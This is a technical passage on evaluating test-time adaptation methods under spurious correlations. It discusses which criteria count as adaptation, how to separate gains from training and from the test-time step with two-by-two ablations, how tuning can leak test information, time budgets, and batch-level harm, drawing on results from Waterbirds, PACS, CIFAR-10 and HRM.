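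A 2025 poster by Yu, Zhou and colleagues, *Causal Fine-Tuning of Pre-trained Language Models for Robust Test Time Adaptation*, presents this as adaptation. Whether it is depends on where the other texts (x′) come from, since C requires only the current review. The poster says the average runs over "the entire dataset" without specifying which. The 2024 paper assumes that the only observed data come from the training setting, which suggests training texts. If so, the method would use no test data beyond the input itself. It would lower no loss at test time, carry nothing over between inputs and, sampling aside, give a review the same answer whatever platform the other test reviews come from. It would be a more robust classifier but would meet none of the four criteria. If the other texts came from the current test batch instead, other test inputs could influence the answer, though nothing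 in the formula would make that influence helpful.

The poster's results could easily be taken as a sign of adaptation. Yu and colleagues trained on data with the spurious link set at 90% and tested with it set at levels from 90% down to 10%. They report F1, which combines precision and recall:

| Strength of the link at test time | 90% | 70% | 50% | 30% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 92.89 | 81.89 | 71.20 | 60.23 | 49.24 |
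| Causal Fine-Tuning | 93.03 | 84.16 | 75.83 | 67.06 | 58.40 |

The advantage grows from 0.14 points to 9.16 as the link reverses. Any fixed classifier that relies less on the cue produces the same pattern, so the growth does not show a response to the shift. In the toy example, a head with weights (1, 0.2) does no better than the original head when every bird is on its usual background. When every bird is on the opposite one, the new head gets them all right and the original head gets them all wrong. The new head did not change between the two test sets and was better suited to the second from the start.

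Yazdan Parast, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *HSFM*, do revise feature vectors, and they do so to counter spurious correlations, but the vectors belong to training images. Their method keeps the feature extractor frozen and works as follows:

1. Take a class-balanced set of training images and treat their feature vectors, H, as values to adjust.
2. Find the labelled validation images in each class on which the current head has the highest loss.
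3. Train the head for a few steps on H, and measure the loss of the resulting head on those hard images.
4. Work out how that loss depends on H, through the head's training steps, and adjust the vectors to lower it:

H ← H − η∇_H L_hard(head trained on H).

5. After several such adjustments, train the head on the revised vectors, and return to step 2.

For example, the method might change a waterbird on water from (1, 1) to (1, −1) and keep the label "waterbird". Training on the original vector raises the head's background weight, and training on the edited one lowers it. The method doesn't need group labels, because the hard images stand in for the groups where the cue fails.

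At test time, the frozen extractor computes a new picture's features and the finished head classifies them. Those features never change, so HSFM meets none of the four criteria. It is a form of last-layer retraining that edits its own training examples. Yazdan Parast and colleagues present it as robust classification, not as test-time adaptation, although they use the word "adaptation" for the steps that train the head. Unlike editing the test picture's features, which can look similar in a diagram, editing training features to build a better head cannot take account of anything in the test data.

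### What a response to spurious shift requires

A corrupted picture contains some evidence of the corruption, so a system can reasonably try to repair it using only that picture. But a system can't tell from one picture of a waterbird in a forest how common such pictures have become, because the picture looks the same in the training set, in a balanced test set and in a test set where the correlation has reversed.

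A method that handles each input separately therefore uses the same classifier on every test set, barring randomness, so f_A and f_B are identical and neither can beat the other. This rules out a useful response for all episodic methods that work from one input at a time, including energy-based adaptation and the version of TACT that trims only the feature vector. The criterion would be much too narrow as a definition of adaptation for the whole field, because these methods can work well on corrupted images one at a time, and the field calls that adaptation. It is more useful for testing the specific claim that a system has adapted to a change in the correlation between cue and label.

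A method can fail the test and still work well. For example, a projection that removes exactly the background direction classifies all four toy groups correctly, whatever their proportions. It doesn't require an estimate of those proportions, so "robust" describes it better than "adaptive".

A system gains from responding to the shift only when the best answer to the same picture differs from one test set to another. For example, the blurry bird on land from Sun and colleagues' setting is probably a landbird under the training frequencies but probably a waterbird if all four groups are equally common. To choose between those answers, a system needs either other test inputs or outside information, such as the name of the hospital that took an X-ray.

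The exchange required by the criterion would be simple to run for any method whose changes to the model persist. A researcher would adapt one copy of the model to a test set in which most waterbirds are over water and another to a set in which most are over land, freeze both, and score each on new labelled pictures from both settings. DeYO's gain on Waterbirds shows only that the adapted model beats the original under one shift. A model adapted under a different shift might have done just as well.

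## Does the gain come from the test-time step or from training?

DeYO changes an already trained model only after test inputs arrive, so its gain on Waterbirds must come from the test-time step. Methods that also add an auxiliary loss or a refinement module during training are harder to judge, because any improvement in accuracy could come from the changed training, the test-time step, or both.

### The sceptical argument

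A sceptic could argue as follows:

1. The method trains the network with an extra loss or module.
2. That training improves the features even if nothing happens at test time.
3. The paper compares the method only with a network that lacked the extra loss or module.
4. The reported gain may therefore owe nothing to the test-time step.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so the dispute is about whether the second and third premises hold for a given paper. The second is easy to believe for spurious correlations. Correct-N-Contrast uses its contrastive loss only in training, and it raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 62.6% to 88.5%. If someone added a test-time step that did nothing and compared the result with ordinary training, they could report a 26-point gain from "contrastive test-time refinement". Similarly, Yadav and colleagues went from 89.6% to 92.5% by adding contrastive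 pretraining, so a test-time version of their loss would have to beat 92.5% to show a gain from the test-time step.

One reply is that the auxiliary loss may exist to make the test-time step useful. A system can't correct its features by predicting how far an image has been rotated unless it has an output layer trained to predict rotations. An auxiliary loss might even lower accuracy slightly on its own and still be worth having if the test-time step more than makes up for it.

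This is a fair point about credit, but a paper should still compare the specially trained network before and after the step. It also needs evidence that the step is useful, because ordinary auxiliary training isn't designed to make it so. *Self-Supervised Dynamic Networks for Covariate Shift Robustness* (2020) points out that test-time training relies on the assumption that lowering the auxiliary loss will improve the main prediction, but does not directly optimise for this during training.

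The sceptical argument cannot apply to methods added to an already trained model, such as Tent, TACT and SPeaR. Its first premise is false for them because the adapted and unadapted versions have the same training. Their gains may still come from a part of the test-time procedure other than the one named in the paper's title, such as SPeaR's blended normalisation statistics.

Niu and colleagues make a related distinction based on when an improvement becomes available. They call it test-time intelligence when a system uses test inputs to do better within the current deployment, and training-time amortisation when engineers save those inputs to train a later version.

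### Four versions of one model

The standard way to separate two causes is to try every combination of them. Here that means training with and without the auxiliary loss, and running each network with and without refinement. These accuracies are invented:

| | No refinement | Refinement |
|---|---|---|
| No auxiliary loss | 60 | 61 |
| Auxiliary loss | 70 | 73 |

A paper that reported only the 60 and the 73 would credit the method with 13 points. The auxiliary loss brings 10 of them with no refinement at all. Refinement adds 3 points to the network that trained with the loss, but only 1 point to the network that didn't. The difference between those two gains is the interaction:

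73 − 70 − 61 + 60 = 2.

The 13 points therefore divide into 10 from the loss alone, 1 from refinement alone and 2 that appear only when both are present. If the loss is really there to support the refinement, this interaction should be large. If the combination scored 73 and every other configuration scored 60, all 13 points would come from the interaction, and the reply to the sceptic would be entirely right.

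Small interactions are hard to measure because they combine the errors of four accuracies. If each accuracy had an independent standard error of 1 point, the interaction would have a standard error of 2 points, as large as the effect. Testing the same trained networks with and without refinement cancels some of that noise, but a researcher would still need to repeat the training several times. For spurious shift, all four accuracies should be worst-group accuracies.

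### Why deleting a module is a poor test

Many papers fill the "no refinement" column by removing the module from the trained network, which can make a useless module look essential.

Suppose a toy network trains with a module that multiplies the background number by 0.2, followed by the usual head with weights (1, 1.5). The background's effective weight is then only 0.3, and the network classifies all four groups correctly. Deleting the module restores the full weight of 1.5, and the network fails on the two mismatched groups. But a network trained without the module could have learned a head with weights (1, 0.3) and made exactly the same predictions as the network with the module. The deletion therefore shows that this head had come to depend on the module, not that a network needs one.

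A fairer control trains a second network without the module, using the same data and tuning effort. This network should have about the same number of parameters, in case the module helped only by making the original network bigger. It should also match the original's computation, because a small module that runs 16 times uses far more computation than its size suggests. For TACT, a natural control would average the model's predictions over the same altered copies.

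Another control keeps the refinement running but swaps the refinement signals of different pictures. A method that depends on the current input should then do worse. For example, the edit that suits a landbird on water, (0, −1), lowers the score of the waterbird on land from −0.5 to −2. If accuracy stays the same, the step is behaving like an additional fixed layer. For methods that summarise a batch, the tester can swap the batches instead.

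### Test-time training and its baseline

*Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2019), which introduced test-time training, already included the most important of these controls. Its image classifiers learn to predict both what a picture shows and how far it has been rotated (0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees). At test time, the standard version takes ten gradient steps on the rotation task for each picture and then resets. The paper compares this version with ordinary training and with joint training, which uses the rotation task during training but leaves the model fixed afterwards.

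Their accuracies, in per cent, divide like this:

| Test data | Ordinary training | Joint training | Joint training and test-time step | Gain from training | Further gain from the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (no shift) | 91.1 | 91.9 | 92.1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| CIFAR-10.1 (new photographs) | 82.6 | 83.3 | 84.1 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Video frames, 30 classes | 62.7 | 63.5 | 63.8 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Video frames, 7 classes | 41.4 | 42.4 | 45.2 | 1.0 | 2.8 |

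Part of the gain in every row comes from training. On the 30-class video frames, most of the gain was there before the test-time step, which added 0.3 points, or about three of the 1,109 clips. On the newly collected photographs, the step added 16 correct classifications out of 2,000. On corrupted images, however, the online version often beat joint training by more than 10 points, a difference that training alone can't explain.

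One cell of the two-by-two table is necessarily missing because this test-time step can't be run on an ordinary network. The step needs a loss from a trained rotation layer, which a network doesn't have without joint training.

The results for individual classes suggest when the step helps. In the seven-class video test, it raised accuracy on dogs from 15.5% to 21.6% but left airplanes at 70.2%. Most of the airplane frames have black margins on two sides, which reveal the rotation even if the model doesn't recognise the object. Across 75 sets of corrupted images, Sun and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.93 between the improvement from the standard test-time step and how closely the gradients of the rotation and classification losses aligned. This supports the reply to the sceptic that the step is more useful when its loss suits the main task. Under spurious shift, the rotation task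 might suit the main task badly, because a horizon shows which way up a picture is regardless of which bird is in front of it.

### Training a loss to suit the step

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Improved Test-Time Adaptation for Domain Generalization*, tried to build that agreement into training. Their auxiliary loss compares a picture's feature vector z with a version z′ whose style has been altered:

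L = ‖f_w(z − z′)‖.

Here f_w is a small network that determines which differences matter. Training adjusts it so that the gradient of L points in the same direction as the gradient of the classification loss. At test time, the method inserts new layers after each block of the feature extractor and adjusts only those layers to lower L.

They tested it on PACS, where the shift is a change of style. The results come close to a complete two-by-two table:

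| | No test-time step | Test-time step |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 81.4% | 82.4% |
| Training with the learned loss | 82.8% | 83.8% |

The training loss alone adds 1.4 points, and the test-time step adds 1.0 with or without it. That is surprising, because the loss was designed to make the step work. But the two rows don't use the same step, since an ordinary network has no learned f_w and the top row uses entropy instead. Results also vary by 0.3 to 0.8 points between runs.

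Training's share of the gain varied by style. It supplied 3.4 of the 4.8 points gained on paintings, but only 0.6 of the 2.6 gained on cartoons. The choice of which layers to update also mattered. With the same trained network and loss, updating the normalisation layers instead of the new ones gave 82.4%, slightly below the result with no adaptation.

### Refinement loops

The strongest evidence for the sceptical view comes from the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), a network with only 27 million parameters that the Singapore laboratory Sapient released in 2025. HRM works on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles about transforming coloured grids. Its outer loop predicts an answer, then either stops or feeds the prediction back for another round. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, tested which of HRM's components mattered in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*.

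Adding one round of refinement raised accuracy by 13 points, and going from one loop to eight doubled it. But the networks had also trained with different numbers of loops, so training could also explain the gains. To separate the two effects, ARC Prize took a network that had trained with up to 16 loops and ran it with 1, 4, 8 and 16. With a single loop, which involves no refinement, it beat a network trained with a single loop by more than 15 points. Running more loops at inference made less difference.

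A network trained with 16 loops is at a disadvantage when it has to stop after one, for the same reason that deleting a module is an unfair test. It still won the comparison by a wide margin, so training with the loop must have improved what a single pass can do.

HRM also shows how hard it can be to match two models in every respect. An ordinary transformer with the same number of parameters came within about 5 points of HRM without any tuning, and equalled it when both used one loop. But HRM does more computation per loop, which may explain some of the remaining gap.

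HRM trains on the worked examples that accompany the evaluation puzzles, though never on the answers to the puzzles themselves. When ARC Prize removed all the other training puzzles, accuracy fell only from 41% to 31%. ARC Prize concluded that HRM is a form of test-time training from scratch. A gain from training with the loop may therefore come from learning about the test puzzles before the final inference rather than during it.

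A comparison from image generation is less decisive. In *One Pass Is Not Enough*, Esmaeilzadeh, Jolicoeur-Martineau and colleagues (2026) replaced the small network that turns random noise into a style vector with one that refines the vector repeatedly. They kept the rest of the generator and the training schedule the same. On CIFAR-10, the FID score, which measures how far generated pictures are from real ones, fell from 5.69 to 3.97, while the time per picture rose only from 6.4 to 6.7 milliseconds. This is good evidence that the refining network as a whole helps, but the two networks differ both in how they were trained and in how they run, so we can't tell from the two scores how much of the gain comes from each difference.

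The effect of inference is easier to isolate when a network applies the same rule in every round. Mojžíšek, Hůla and colleagues (2025), in *Geometric Reasoning in the Embedding Space*, trained such a network to locate hidden points on a grid from clues such as "B is the midpoint of A and C". The network repeatedly updates a vector for each unknown point, then reads the positions from these vectors. Because the rounds share their weights, a user can run more of them on a harder problem without changing any parameter. If accuracy changes with the number of rounds, inference must be the cause, although extra rounds may help only if the network was trained with several.

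### What spurious correlations add

None of these experiments tests a spurious correlation. Nor does any feature-refinement method described so far report all four cells of the two-by-two table for one, if it trains with its own auxiliary loss. But results from earlier sections can fill the table for some related methods. All the figures are percentages, and those for Waterbirds and ColoredMNIST are worst-group accuracies:

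| Test | Neither | Special training only | Test-time step only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed cue, synthetic (Eastwood and colleagues) | 9.9 | 74.7 | 9.9 | 89.2 |
| Waterbirds, several heads with SAR (Hi-Vec) | 64.90 | 60.31 | 53.41 | 55.61 |
| ColoredMNIST, several heads with SAR (Hi-Vec) | 20.05 | 21.02 | 12.36 | 15.68 |
| ColoredMNIST, several heads with DeYO (Hi-Vec) | 20.05 | 21.02 | 67.39 | 68.62 |

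The synthetic test favours the reply to the sceptic. Training a predictor on stable features accounts for most of the gain, but the test-time step adds 14.5 points to that predictor and nothing to the ordinary one. The step needs pseudo-labels that don't come from the misleading feature, and only the predictor trained on stable features can supply them. The test-time step is not identical for the two predictors, since the ordinary one is retrained on its own predictions.

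On ColoredMNIST, DeYO's test-time step adds about 47 points with or without the special training, so training does not explain the gain.

The Waterbirds row shows how a partial comparison can mislead, because the combination beats SAR alone but not the ordinary model with neither addition.

In these rows, the "both" column includes more than SAR or DeYO, because Hi-Vec also chooses between heads at test time. Hi-Vec's figures for the ordinary network match those of Lee and colleagues to the second decimal place, so they may come from that earlier paper. If so, the single-head and multi-head networks were not trained side by side.

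### Who chose the settings?

A test-time method has settings that an unadapted model lacks, such as the step size and the number of steps. If a researcher chooses them using test-set labels, the results with refinement get an advantage that the results without it can't have.

Suppose a test-time step has no real effect, and a researcher tries 12 settings whose measured gains scatter around zero with a standard deviation of half a point. If the errors are independent, the best of the 12 will show a gain of about 0.8 points on average, which is as large as the effect of the test-time step on CIFAR-10.1. If "zero steps" is also an option, the method cannot look worse than no adaptation.

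Chen and colleagues avoided this on PACS by choosing settings with held-out pictures from the training styles. That solution is flawed under spurious shift because held-out pictures from the Waterbirds training set contain the same link between bird and background, so tuning on them would favour settings that preserve the link. A labelled validation set with equal groups would fix this, but an engineer who had one could retrain the head instead. A method that needs such labels for tuning should therefore have head retraining as its baseline.

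Test data can leak into a method even without its labels. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) presents OSCAR, which finds the parts of an image that a classifier uses as a shortcut. In one task, the label is hair colour and the shortcut is gender. OSCAR compares three networks: the classifier under examination, a second trained on balanced data, and a third trained to predict gender. For each network, it ranks image regions by their average importance across a test set. If the classifier's ranking resembles the third network's, the classifier is probably using the shortcut.

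Achara and colleagues then weaken the suspect regions at test time, which can narrow the gaps in accuracy between groups. The classifier doesn't change, so the sceptical argument that the gain comes from training doesn't apply. But the region rankings come from test images. A clean evaluation would divide those images into folds, use some folds to find the regions and choose how much to weaken them, and measure accuracy on the others.

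Results can also depend on the trained model a researcher starts with. *On Pitfalls of Test-Time Adaptation* (2023) introduced the TTAB benchmark, which goes beyond covariate shift. In *Tempora*, Sreeram, Kwon and Mascolo (2026) describe it as a critique of how sensitive adaptation is to its settings and to the choice of pretrained model. They also list two later benchmarks that make the stream of inputs more realistic. BoTTA limits the amount of data and lets conditions change, and UniTTA generates 36 kinds of stream.

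### Counting the time

Whether a gain comes from training or from inference matters in practice because better training doesn't make the model slower to run, whereas a test-time step adds time for every input it handles. The usual evaluation ignores this delay by waiting for the method to finish each batch before supplying the next.

Sreeram and colleagues put several kinds of time pressure on test-time methods. In the strictest, batches arrive at fixed intervals, and the system loses any that it is too busy to process. The score is then

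U = α × (accuracy on the batches it processed),

where α is the share of batches processed. If an unadapted model keeps up with the stream at accuracy a₀, an adapted one has to exceed a₀/α to be worth running. A method that misses half the batches must double the accuracy.

Under this rule, the 3-point gain from refinement in the invented figures looks fragile. The network with the auxiliary loss scores 70 without refinement and 73α with it, so refinement helps only if α is above 96%. Missing one batch in 20 would eliminate that gain but leave the 10 points from training.

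Other scenarios in *Tempora* gradually reduce the value of late answers, or set a fixed total budget for adaptation. CMF, the method that most often won without a time limit, lost in 211 of 240 combinations of time limit and image corruption, and no single method replaced it as the winner. These results concern corruption, but adaptation time would count against a method in the same way if the shift were a broken cue.

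### Batches that get worse

A test-time step can help on average and still do a lot of damage in some conditions. In *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a simple intervention on PACS. It recomputes normalisation statistics on each batch and averages the predictions for the original and mirrored pictures. It worked well when the styles arrived in blocks or mixed together. When the pictures arrived grouped by class, its accuracy was 22.58%, compared with 50.88% for the unchanged model.

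The likely cause is the same problem that limits TALOR. Subtracting the average of a one-class batch also removes the evidence for that class. In a toy batch of waterbirds, half over water and half over land, the subtraction leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), so every prediction depends only on the background.

Zhang and colleagues use two measures that detect such failures. Net batch harm is the number of extra errors in the batches that got worse, divided by the total number of test inputs. Improvements in other batches don't offset it. If five of ten equal-sized batches gain 10 points of accuracy and the other five lose 8, the average gain is 1 point but the net batch harm is 4. The other measure counts new errors, which are predictions that were correct before the intervention and wrong after it. For a spurious cue, it would help to count these separately for each group, because a step can correct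 errors on waterbirds on land at the expense of new errors on waterbirds on water.

PORTAL, the paper's own system, chooses between the unchanged model and several interventions for each batch. It obtains the true labels of a few inputs, checks which option predicts them correctly, and stops collecting labels when more could not change the choice or would not help enough to justify collecting them. On the images grouped by class, it reached 51.28% and cut net batch harm from 32.41 points to 0.34.

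In another experiment on PACS, applying a fixed intervention to every batch lowered accuracy by 5.80 points. When the system used three well-chosen labels per batch to decide whether to apply it, the same intervention raised accuracy by 2.26 points, or by 1.79 on the pictures whose labels the system had not seen. The difference came from choosing when to intervene. On VLCS, a collection drawn from four photograph datasets, this selection reduced the loss from 11.26 points to 0.35 but did not produce a gain.

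When Zhang and colleagues used the labels to train new classifiers for later batches, as well as for selection, accuracy on PACS rose from 59.68% to 72.64%. This gain arises during deployment, but it comes from supervised learning. The proper baseline is therefore another method that uses the same labels, rather than Tent or DeYO, which use none.
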